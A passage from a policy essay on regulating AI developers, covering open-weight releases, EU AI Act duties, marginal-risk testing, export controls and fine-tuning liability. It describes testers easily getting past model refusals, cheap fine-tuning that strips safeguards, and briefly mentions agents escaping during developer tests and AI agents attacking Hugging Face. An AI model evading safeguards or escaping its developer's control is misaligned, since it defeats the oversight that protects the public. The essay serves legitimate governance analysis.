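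Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A medicine usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI service can likewise become dangerous after release if attackers find a new way around its safeguards, so Ball and Ramakrishnan want oversight to continue. A covered company could report dangerous new abilities at regular intervals, without anyone having to decide which changes had created a "new model".

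A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. A spending threshold would also cover a research company that spent $5 billion a year but sold nothing, which the revenue thresholds in California, New York and Illinois would exempt from most duties.

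After choosing which companies to regulate, lawmakers must still decide what to require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some duty of transparency is warranted but take no position on stricter options, such as independent audits or constant inspections like those at nuclear power plants. A company-wide duty could therefore include a capability limit, but it doesn't have to. If it did, companies would have to test their models based on how much they spend instead of how much computation they use.

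The bigger gap would appear once smaller firms could build dangerous models. If a model that cost $20 million to train could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its developer might be far below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing such models could threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close international cooperation. They would instead invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly by using frontier models for defence.

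### Harms that justify a duty on developers

A duty on developers is easiest to justify when a model gives its user the skill to do severe damage, the law probably cannot reach or deter that user, and the developer still controls access. E's cyberattack meets these conditions if the target is, say, a hospital network or power grid and E needs A's hosted model to carry it out. The argument is even stronger for agents that escape during a developer's own tests, since there may be no outside user to bind.

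Faults that many products inherit from one model, such as bias or leaked personal data, can justify requiring the developer to test and correct the model, but they rarely justify keeping it from the public. Emotion scoring gives little reason to bind the developer, because the deployer can stop it more easily.

The argument also depends on A being able to refuse E, which A can no longer do once it publishes the weights.

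## Open weights and what the law can still reach after release

A firm that keeps a model on its own servers can later change who may use it. A, the developer, loses that power once it publishes the weights. A duty that relies on A must therefore achieve its purpose before publication, while a duty on D, the employer, hardly changes.

### Controls that the developer loses

| Control | Hosted access | After the weights are public |
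|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | A can retrain the model when people find a way past them | users can remove them by altering the model |
| Filters | A checks every request and answer | each user decides whether to run any |
| Monitoring | A can see patterns across an account | A sees nothing |
| Account checks | A can ask who E is before granting access | E downloads a file |
| Correction | A changes the model for everyone at once | A can publish a better version, but old copies keep working |
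| Withdrawal | A switches the model off | impossible once others hold copies |

Refusals are the only control in the table that is copied along with the weights, and they seem to offer little protection. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking skills of two Chinese open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar result from the non-profit SaferAI. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, so E would not need to remove refusals from such a model.

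The same loss of control makes open models useful to honest firms. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to A, and A cannot withdraw or change the model once the hospital depends on it. Researchers can study the weights directly. Open models also helped Hugging Face fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

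Size limits who can run the largest open models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts its weights at roughly 1.4 terabytes, so running it takes a server with many specialised chips. E would probably have to rent such a server or use a copy hosted by a cloud company, and the law can reach the companies that provide either. But this obstacle is temporary. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

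### What remains of each duty

A capability limit can constrain an open-weight model only before release, when developer A decides whether to publish the weights. After that, a regulator can fine A for a bad decision but cannot reverse it, and the limit can affect only A's next model. If the European Commission asked A to recall an open model under Article 93 of the AI Act, A could close the official download page, but people could keep running the copies they already had.

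Mistakes in testing are more expensive when a model's weights are published. Suppose a developer's tests miss an ability that attackers use to cause $2 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and finds and fixes the problem after three months, the damage is $6 million. If it has published the weights and the ability stays useful to attackers for three years, the damage is $72 million. A legislature could reasonably demand much more testing before an open release than before a hosted one.

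A developer can at least delay publishing a model's weights to allow time for testing. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot offered K3 through its own service for 11 days before it published the weights. That gave the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), time to test the model and publish their results four days before the weights came out. The testers could report what they found, but they had no power to delay a release that would be permanent. A law could make such a hosted period compulsory and let a regulator extend it.

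A use ban prohibits the same conduct by the same people after a model's weights are released. If D downloads an open model and uses it to read candidates' emotions, D breaks point (f) of Article 5 just as it would with A's hosted chatbot. An inspector can still visit D, but A has no logs to hand over and no account to close. If a recruiter ran the model on an office computer and deleted the conversation, the best evidence might be gone.

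For E the loss is greater. The police can no longer ask A who requested help with an attack, so they have to start from the victim's network, E's devices or the company that rented E the chips. This is already a problem. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, and DeepSeek cannot cut off an attacker who runs a private copy.

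### The European exemptions for open source

Many open-source developers are volunteers or researchers who earn nothing from their work, which gives lawmakers reason to spare them some duties. Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI *systems* released under free and open-source licences. The Act still applies if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, if the system falls under the prohibitions in Article 5, or if it falls under Article 50, which requires, for example, that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. The ban on emotion recognition therefore still applies to C, the firm that sells the interview tool, if it gives the tool away with its code, and to D if it chooses free software.

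A separate exemption covers *models*. Under Article 53(2), a provider does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on its model if it publishes the weights, architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption can leave C without documentation it may need to find faults in the model before D relies on C's tool.

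The lighter rules do not extend to models with systemic risk. Article 55 binds their providers whether or not they publish the weights, which is sensible because publication makes a dangerous ability harder to contain. But the presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ training operations, and strong open models have stayed below it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, all open models from the winter of 2025–26, each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The original GPT-4 scored 126 with almost four times as much training computation. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but the duty to mitigate will achieve little unless it does so before the weights are published. The American thresholds of 10²⁶ operations are about 17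 times the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

Kimi K3 probably crosses the European threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, a short fragment of text. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters at a time, so it would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, and many recent models train on more than that.

Kimi K3's licence may also fall outside the exemption. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, a business that sells access to language models and has annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat such a requirement as incompatible with a free and open-source licence. K3 may well get no relief under either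 part of the test, even though people often call it "open source".

### Marginal risk

Many defenders of open models argue that the law should judge a release by how much danger it adds. Suppose criminals would carry out 200 successful attacks on hospitals a year without A's weights and 230 with them. The marginal risk is 30 attacks a year. If the hospitals could improve their defences within a few months and bring the total down to 210, the lasting addition would be ten.

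Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a test with six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including the attacker and the method.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Find evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
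6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They found that existing research did not establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. That was a fair criticism of studies that did not measure uplift over a search engine, but the finding concerns the models of early 2024.

The result of the test depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare its model with a library, with rivals' hosted models or with open models that people can already download. The last comparison is the easiest to pass, and it can mislead if every developer uses it. If each of ten successive releases raises the number of successful attacks by 5%, each developer can truthfully call its own addition small, even though attacks have risen by 63% in total. A legislature can avoid this by specifying the baseline. New York's RAISE Act partly does this by leaving out what rival chatbots already provide.

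OpenAI applied a version of the test to gpt-oss, an open model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to the web, and on security puzzles in a programming environment. They then compared the trained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other companies' open models.

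Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not advance the frontier substantially. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the weights.

The further training makes this a better test than one of the unaltered model. But OpenAI designed the study, judged the result and wanted to release the model, and an attacker might later find a better method. The comparison also became outdated quickly. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss scored 141 and o3 scored 147, but by April 2026 the open model Kimi K2.6 had reached 152. The index does not measure hacking or biology directly, but showing that one open model was weaker than o3 provides no reassurance about open models that are generally stronger.

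A marginal-risk test should compare price as well as the best score. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less skilled in those simulations, but an attacker may accept that in return for about 70 attempts at the price of one with Opus.

### Safeguards that last

If users can remove refusals, a developer might instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering texts about dual-use biology out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then tried to put the missing knowledge back.

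The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had often failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities from the filtering. However, the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right documents would therefore gain more from such a model than its poor test scores suggest.

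The experiment used small models and measured knowledge related to biological threats, so it does not establish that filtering would work on a model the size of K3. Filtering is also likely to work less well for hacking, because repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it, while most jobs do not require papers on dangerous pathogens.

Some Chinese developers are still trying to limit the capabilities of their open-weight models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such reductions may not last once people alter the weights, so a regulator should want tests of altered copies as well as the published version. Alibaba took the safer course of withholding the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

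### Two releases in the summer of 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order, an export control directive, as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, according to the firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

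The government gave no specific details of its concern. Malay Mail's *US bans foreign access to Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public could use Fable 5 with safeguards, while a smaller group of customers could use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. A developer can offer one model on two sets of terms like this only if it hosts the model.

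Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time (Fast Company Middle East, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*). About two weeks later, it received limited permission to release Mythos 5 (Kitson, 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*).

Chinese companies kept releasing models in the meantime. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that GLM-5.2 had impressed developers while the administration was still debating how to release the Anthropic models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, 45 days after the American order. Once the weights were public, Washington could not restrict K3 by order as it had restricted Fable 5.

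The order of events and the early results made it easy to conclude that the government withheld an ability that a Chinese company then gave away. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 approached the performance of Fable. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 in a comparison of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website.

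K3 was much weaker than the best American models at hacking, the ability that prompted the American order. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The most capable models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, for 20 of the flaws on average, while K3 did so for none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

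K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which had reached step 11, and K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a path for the attacker, so the result suggests that K3 could break into a small, badly protected company if someone gave it initial access, but does not show that it could defeat a well-run security team.

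The case does not show that the American order was pointless, because K3 did not replace what the order withheld, at least for hacking. The order also did not cause the release, since Moonshot could hardly have trained such a large model from scratch in five weeks.

### How many months a limit might buy

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a national limit could keep an ability scarce. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. In April, for example, Kimi K2.6 reached a score that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November.

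The gap between open and closed models is probably wider for hacking. AISI found that on short tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and in long simulated attacks it matched models released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Lyptus Research estimated a gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind.

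Four months is closer to the low end of the estimates than to the middle. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier in general ability, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap may be almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

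Suppose the United States bars A from offering a new model to the public but lets vetted security firms use it. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, those firms have that long to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a similar model. If A gives the firms access two months before its planned launch, they have six to nine months.

The limit achieves less than this if A would otherwise have offered the model with good safeguards. If those safeguards would have stopped 90% of serious misuse, the limit prevents only the remaining 10% during the 17 to 30 weeks, which is equivalent to preventing about two or three weeks of unguarded access. It prevents the full 17 to 30 weeks of unguarded access only if A was going to publish the weights or if its safeguards did not work. The American government seems to have feared the latter.

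By these estimates, an open equivalent of Fable 5, which appeared in early June 2026, would arrive between early October 2026 and early January 2027. AISI warns against such predictions because two closed models from April 2026 made unusually large jumps that open developers may take longer to repeat. In mid-October the leading open model still matched only closed models from about April or earlier.

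People who think such limits are futile can point out that the ability becomes public anyway. Meanwhile, the restricted company loses customers, and Kitson cites a CNBC report that American restrictions may help Chinese competitors. A foreign firm that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off. Defenders also lose access, as they did in June when Anthropic had to cut off every customer.

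The case for delay is that defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use the gap to prepare, as AISI describes it. But a repair protects users only once they install it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Firms would have to spend the extra months distributing repairs as well as writing them.

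The second view is more convincing for hacking, provided defenders keep their access. If a limit shuts them out, as the June order did at first, they can do little with the time it gives them to prepare. A national limit is unlikely to keep an ability scarce for good, and a government that needs several years to replace old hospital computers will gain little from seven months.

The length of the gap also depends on policy. Anthropic and American officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 by *distillation* (training one model on another's answers). If they are right, checks on bulk use of hosted models could slow open competitors as well as individual criminals. Chips are another point of control. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at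 the right chokepoints. In November 2026 the US government said data centres would need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) quotes a Chinese investor who calls the combined effect a "total lockdown" in the short term, although Alibaba says it is already training its next models on its own chips.

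The United States has not restricted Chinese open models themselves. Reuters reported in November that officials were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such a rule might embarrass Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, but it would not affect E.

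China may do more to limit these models than the United States can. In October its Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict overseas use of "world-leading" language models. If both countries held back their most dangerous models, the gap would matter less, because fewer developers would be left to close it. But a Chinese ban would apply only to later releases, and Kimi K3's weights are already on computers that neither government controls.

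## Fine-tuning and when the modifier takes on the developer's duty

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and the result may behave quite differently from the model the developer tested. Customers of a hosted model can sometimes do the same through the developer's fine-tuning service. The law must then specify whether A, which trained the original, is still responsible for the new version or whether the modifier is.

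### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning can specialise a model for a use, as when C trains A's model on recorded interviews so that the model scores candidates more consistently. The new skill is harmless in itself, and whether the product is lawful depends on what C sells it for and what D does with it. Use bans and the conditions on high-risk systems deal with this kind of change.

Fine-tuning can also strengthen a dangerous ability. Someone might train A's model on examples of successful attacks until it can break into networks that the original could not. This matters for a capability limit because A's test results now describe a weaker model than the one in use. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques for improving a finished model. Most of the techniques improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase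 in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. If both figures held for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a modifier could use about 3 × 10²³ more and match a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold in the American state laws. The gain would probably be smaller if A had already used the same techniques.

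Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training cheaply, and sometimes by accident, while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. This also undermines a capability limit, because A may have judged its release safe only because of the model's refusals. Such fine-tuning breaks none of the European prohibitions of 2024 until somebody supplies or uses the model's output for a forbidden practice.

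One round of training can have all three effects. If a security company trains a model on hacking exercises, the model becomes more specialised and better at hacking, and it may also refuse strangers' requests less often.

### The one-third test

Under the AI Act's recitals, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model, but no article specifies when it does. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

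If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's total training compute, the Commission sets the line at a third of a legal threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, that is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For other models it is a third of 10²³, the level at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. For a modifier of A's 3 × 10²⁵ model, the line would therefore be 10²⁵ if A had published its total, but only a third as high if A had kept it secret.

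The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same billion extra words takes about ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters. A fixed threshold would cover slight changes to large models but miss thorough changes to small ones.

A modifier that exceeds the threshold takes on duties only for what it changed. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the model's risk.

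The European Commission acknowledges that few modifiers currently meet the criterion, but expects more to do so as they use more computation. Its *General FAQ* presents the number almost as a definition, stating that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one third. The guidelines are more flexible because they treat the number as an indicative criterion, which is evidence of a significant change but not necessarily the only evidence. Neither document binds the courts.

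Teichmann thinks fine-tuners still urgently need clearer guidance. He suggests judging a modification by how far it alters the model's behaviour, or by whether it gives the model a high-risk use. Either criterion could apply to a modification that uses far less than one third of the original model's training compute.

### When a system changes purpose

Article 25 of the AI Act moves duties between firms in a different way. It covers AI *systems*, and only those that are high-risk or become so. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of 2026, makes a firm the provider of a high-risk system if it:

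- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Putting a new name on a high-risk system can have the same effect even if nothing else changes.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original *conformity assessment* (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff then use it to judge employees for promotion, feed it attendance records, and add video analysis. If the original assessment did not cover these changes, they are probably substantial,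 and the retailer becomes the provider.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest year's applications, or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The supplier might replace the tool's model with a newer one. Each change could affect who gets hired, and Schnurr thinks its classification often depends on what the original assessment allowed for. A supplier can therefore reduce later reassessments by defining the original one broadly. Schnurr, who wrote for a research centre whose series had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and do not require reassessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on the subject.

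A system's purpose can change without any technical change. Schnurr describes a company that connects a general-purpose system to a template for filtering CVs, and concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. He is less sure about an employer that gives every employee a chatbot, which recruiters then use to summarise CVs before ranking candidates themselves. If that counted as a change of purpose, many ordinary employers would become providers. AI agents create a further difficulty, because an agent might start ranking employees while pursuing a broader goal, even though nobody chose that purpose for it.

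Once the duties move to a new provider, the first provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help can include technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The first provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Gebru and her colleagues objected in 2023 to letting developers escape their duties with such a disclaimer.

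A supplier of a *model* used in a high-risk system has a separate duty to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The article exempts suppliers of other free and open-source components, but not developers of open general-purpose models. It is unclear how such an agreement would work when C has downloaded the weights and A does not know about C.

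Article 25 offers little protection against E, who wants help with a cyberattack. Schnurr lists changes to safeguards among those that could amount to a substantial modification, but this matters only if the system was already high-risk. A chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone improves its hacking ability and removes its refusals.

### Derivatives under SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have kept more responsibility with the original developer. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Smaller modifications would have produced a "covered model derivative". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care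 that neither its own model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the original developer as "still responsible" for a model that someone else fine-tunes below the limits.

The wording did not quite achieve this. The clause on smaller fine-tuned copies covered those on which the modifier had spent *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $1,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, since unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were both derivatives. A court might have corrected it. Even on the literal reading, A had to consider the risks of later modifications when testing before release, however little those modifications cost.

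The Californian threshold was a fixed number, so it would have diverged from the European one as models grew. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the two are close, at 3 × 10²⁵ in California and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in Europe. For a model trained with ten times as many operations, the European threshold rises to about 3.3 × 10²⁶. Someone who fine-tuned that larger model with 10²⁶ operations would have become its developer in California, but would fall well short of the Commission's criterion.

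### A fine-tune of 10²¹ operations

Suppose A's model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts the European line at 10²⁵. Someone fine-tunes it with 10²¹ operations, one ten-thousandth of that line. Eight chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish in about 35 hours, for roughly $830 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Reaching the line with the same chips would take about 40 years and cost $8.3 million.

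The smaller job may still change what the model will do. The table compares two modifications of this size. In one, C trains the model to assess interviews. In the other, a stranger downloads the weights, removes the refusals and posts the result online. The SB 1047 row assumes a larger original model, because the bill would not have covered one as small as A's.

| Test | C's interview model | The stranger's model without refusals |
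|---|---|---|
| One third of training computation | A remains the only provider of a model | A answers for the original, and probably nobody answers for the altered copy |
| Article 25 | C or D, if it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose | nobody, unless the change concerns a high-risk system |
| SB 1047, as its supporters read it | A, but only for critical harms | A, for critical harms |

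The Commission could try to close the gap in the first row with its general test, since removing a very capable model's refusals may well change its systemic risk significantly, regardless of how much computation it takes. But the stranger could cite the FAQ, and a regulator would find it awkward to impose Article 55 on someone who had spent $830. The stranger also might not be a provider, because the Act's definition requires supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity. If E removes the refusals at home and shares the model with nobody, E does not place it on the market and so cannot become a provider, however much computation E uses.

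A still has some responsibility for the stranger's copy, since Article 55 requires A to assess and mitigate risks from the release and use of its own model. A regulator could argue that A should have expected somebody to remove the refusals. That argument is a reason to judge A's decision to publish the weights, but it doesn't require anyone to test or withdraw the altered copy.

If someone fine-tunes A's model through A's own service, A may itself count as the modifier, because the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. A can also inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model and refuse to run it.

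Lowering the threshold to 10²¹ would not solve the problem, because it would cover C's harmless modification as well as the stranger's. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", a review of whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. The original developer would test its model in general conditions, and the modifier would test the new version in its intended setting. If someone keeps a copy of the original, investigators can give both versions the same request and see which one produces the harmful output. For instance, a fine-tuned model might generate a false criminal accusation against a law professor because its new training data contained news reports of similar accusations at the same university. If the original model did not generate the accusation, the modifier would be the likely source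 of the fault.

Hacker and Holweg also argue that a firm which substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, so victims could sue it over defects. They propose using one definition of substantial modification for both laws, so that any new provider under the AI Act would also be a new manufacturer. This would be simpler for firms, but it would make the definition more important. If the Commission's threshold applied to both laws, the modifier who used 10²¹ operations would escape both a provider's duties and a manufacturer's liability.

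### Three options for downstream developers

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford consider what a legislature could do about "downstream developers", by which they mean anyone who modifies a model that someone else developed. They assume that the law already regulates the original developer.

A legislature could regulate modifiers directly. A regulator could then act against the person who made a dangerous change, and honest modifiers would know what to check. The duty could be light. If the original developer has prepared a *safety case*, a structured argument that its model is safe within certain limits, a modifier might only have to show that the modified version stays within those limits.

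The main difficulty is the number of modifiers. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Over 1,000 organisations used a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models in early 2023, and over 18,000 did by the end of that year. Small firms might leave the market because of the cost of complying, or ignore the rules because they did not expect an inspection. Others might be unable to comply, since a customer with only API access may not notice that it has damaged a safeguard.

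The law could instead require the original developer to guard against modification. The developer might check the identity of customers who want to fine-tune its model, restrict what they can change, and leave a margin in its safety assessment for improvements others make. Many developers already claim to do some of this, and the law would not have to cover thousands of new firms.

However, the regulator would have no direct power over a harmful modifier. A company that could not train on certain data might create a subsidiary to do so. A developer might ban useful modifications to protect itself, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove that it had monitored them. Many of these precautions are also impractical for open models.

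The remaining option is to add no new duties. Governments could clarify how ordinary negligence law applies to modifiers and publish voluntary guidance. This would cost honest firms the least, and courts could deal with harms that no legislature had predicted. But a victim would have to prove that a modifier's carelessness caused the harm, usually with little information about the model. Many small modifiers would lack the resources to follow the guidance, and malicious modifiers would have no reason to.

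Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance as a minimum, and a duty on original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and add safeguards where feasible. They also propose monitoring modifiers and regulating some of them later if enough harm occurs. They found few verifiable cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to establish which model someone used. Waiting for more evidence makes sense for harms that accumulate gradually, but it is riskier for harms such as an attack on a power grid, where the first clear case could be a disaster.

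If governments do regulate modifiers, Williams and colleagues suggest covering only changes to models that the law already regulates. A modifier would have duties if it intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or had other reason to believe that the change might create an unacceptable risk. That reason could be a warning from A, a marked improvement in a dangerous field, or heavy use of computation. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective precautions.

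This test fits the example better than a computation threshold does. It would cover the stranger who removed the refusals for $830, but it would cover C only if C had reason to suspect a problem. A firm that weakened the safeguards by accident would not be covered until it learned of the damage, which would give it reason to believe that its model was dangerous.

### Liability for removing safeguards

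AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, made a similar proposal in April 2026, during the debate on a European ban on sexual deepfakes. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, argue that if someone builds an application on another party's model and removes the model's safeguards, liability should fall on "those who removed the protective measures and misused the model". The provider of the original model would not be liable, and Article 5 would apply to the new system.

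This is fair to A if its safeguards were good, and it gives open-source developers some protection from liability for what strangers do with their models. It also fits Teichmann's principle that responsibility should follow control. A company that sells an altered model under its own name has money and customers to lose, so the threat of liability could well deter it.

The threat does much less to deter someone nobody can identify. The stranger could publish the altered model under an invented name, and E could alter a copy in private. Both are harder to trace because they need so little computation. A job that uses eight chips for a day and a half will hardly stand out among a cloud company's customers.

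The proposal also combines removing a model's refusals with misusing the model, though different people may do each. The stranger might remove the refusals without misusing the model, and any misuse might come from the thousands of others who download it. To cover both cases, a law would have to make removal and misuse separate grounds for liability. It would then need an exception for researchers, who sometimes remove refusals to find out what a model can do.

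If only whoever removed A's safeguards were liable, A would have less reason to make them durable. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann deal with this by keeping providers liable when they fail to add adequate safeguards, and excusing those whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. For open weights, a court would have to decide whether $830 and a weekend counted as considerable effort. If not, many open models would fail the test, though training methods that make models harder to alter might help some pass.

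### The interview tool

C's product raises few of these problems under a use ban because C sells it for a declared purpose. The ban on emotion recognition does not depend on whether C used 10²¹ or 10²⁵ operations, whose model C started from, or whether fine-tuning removed the model's refusals.

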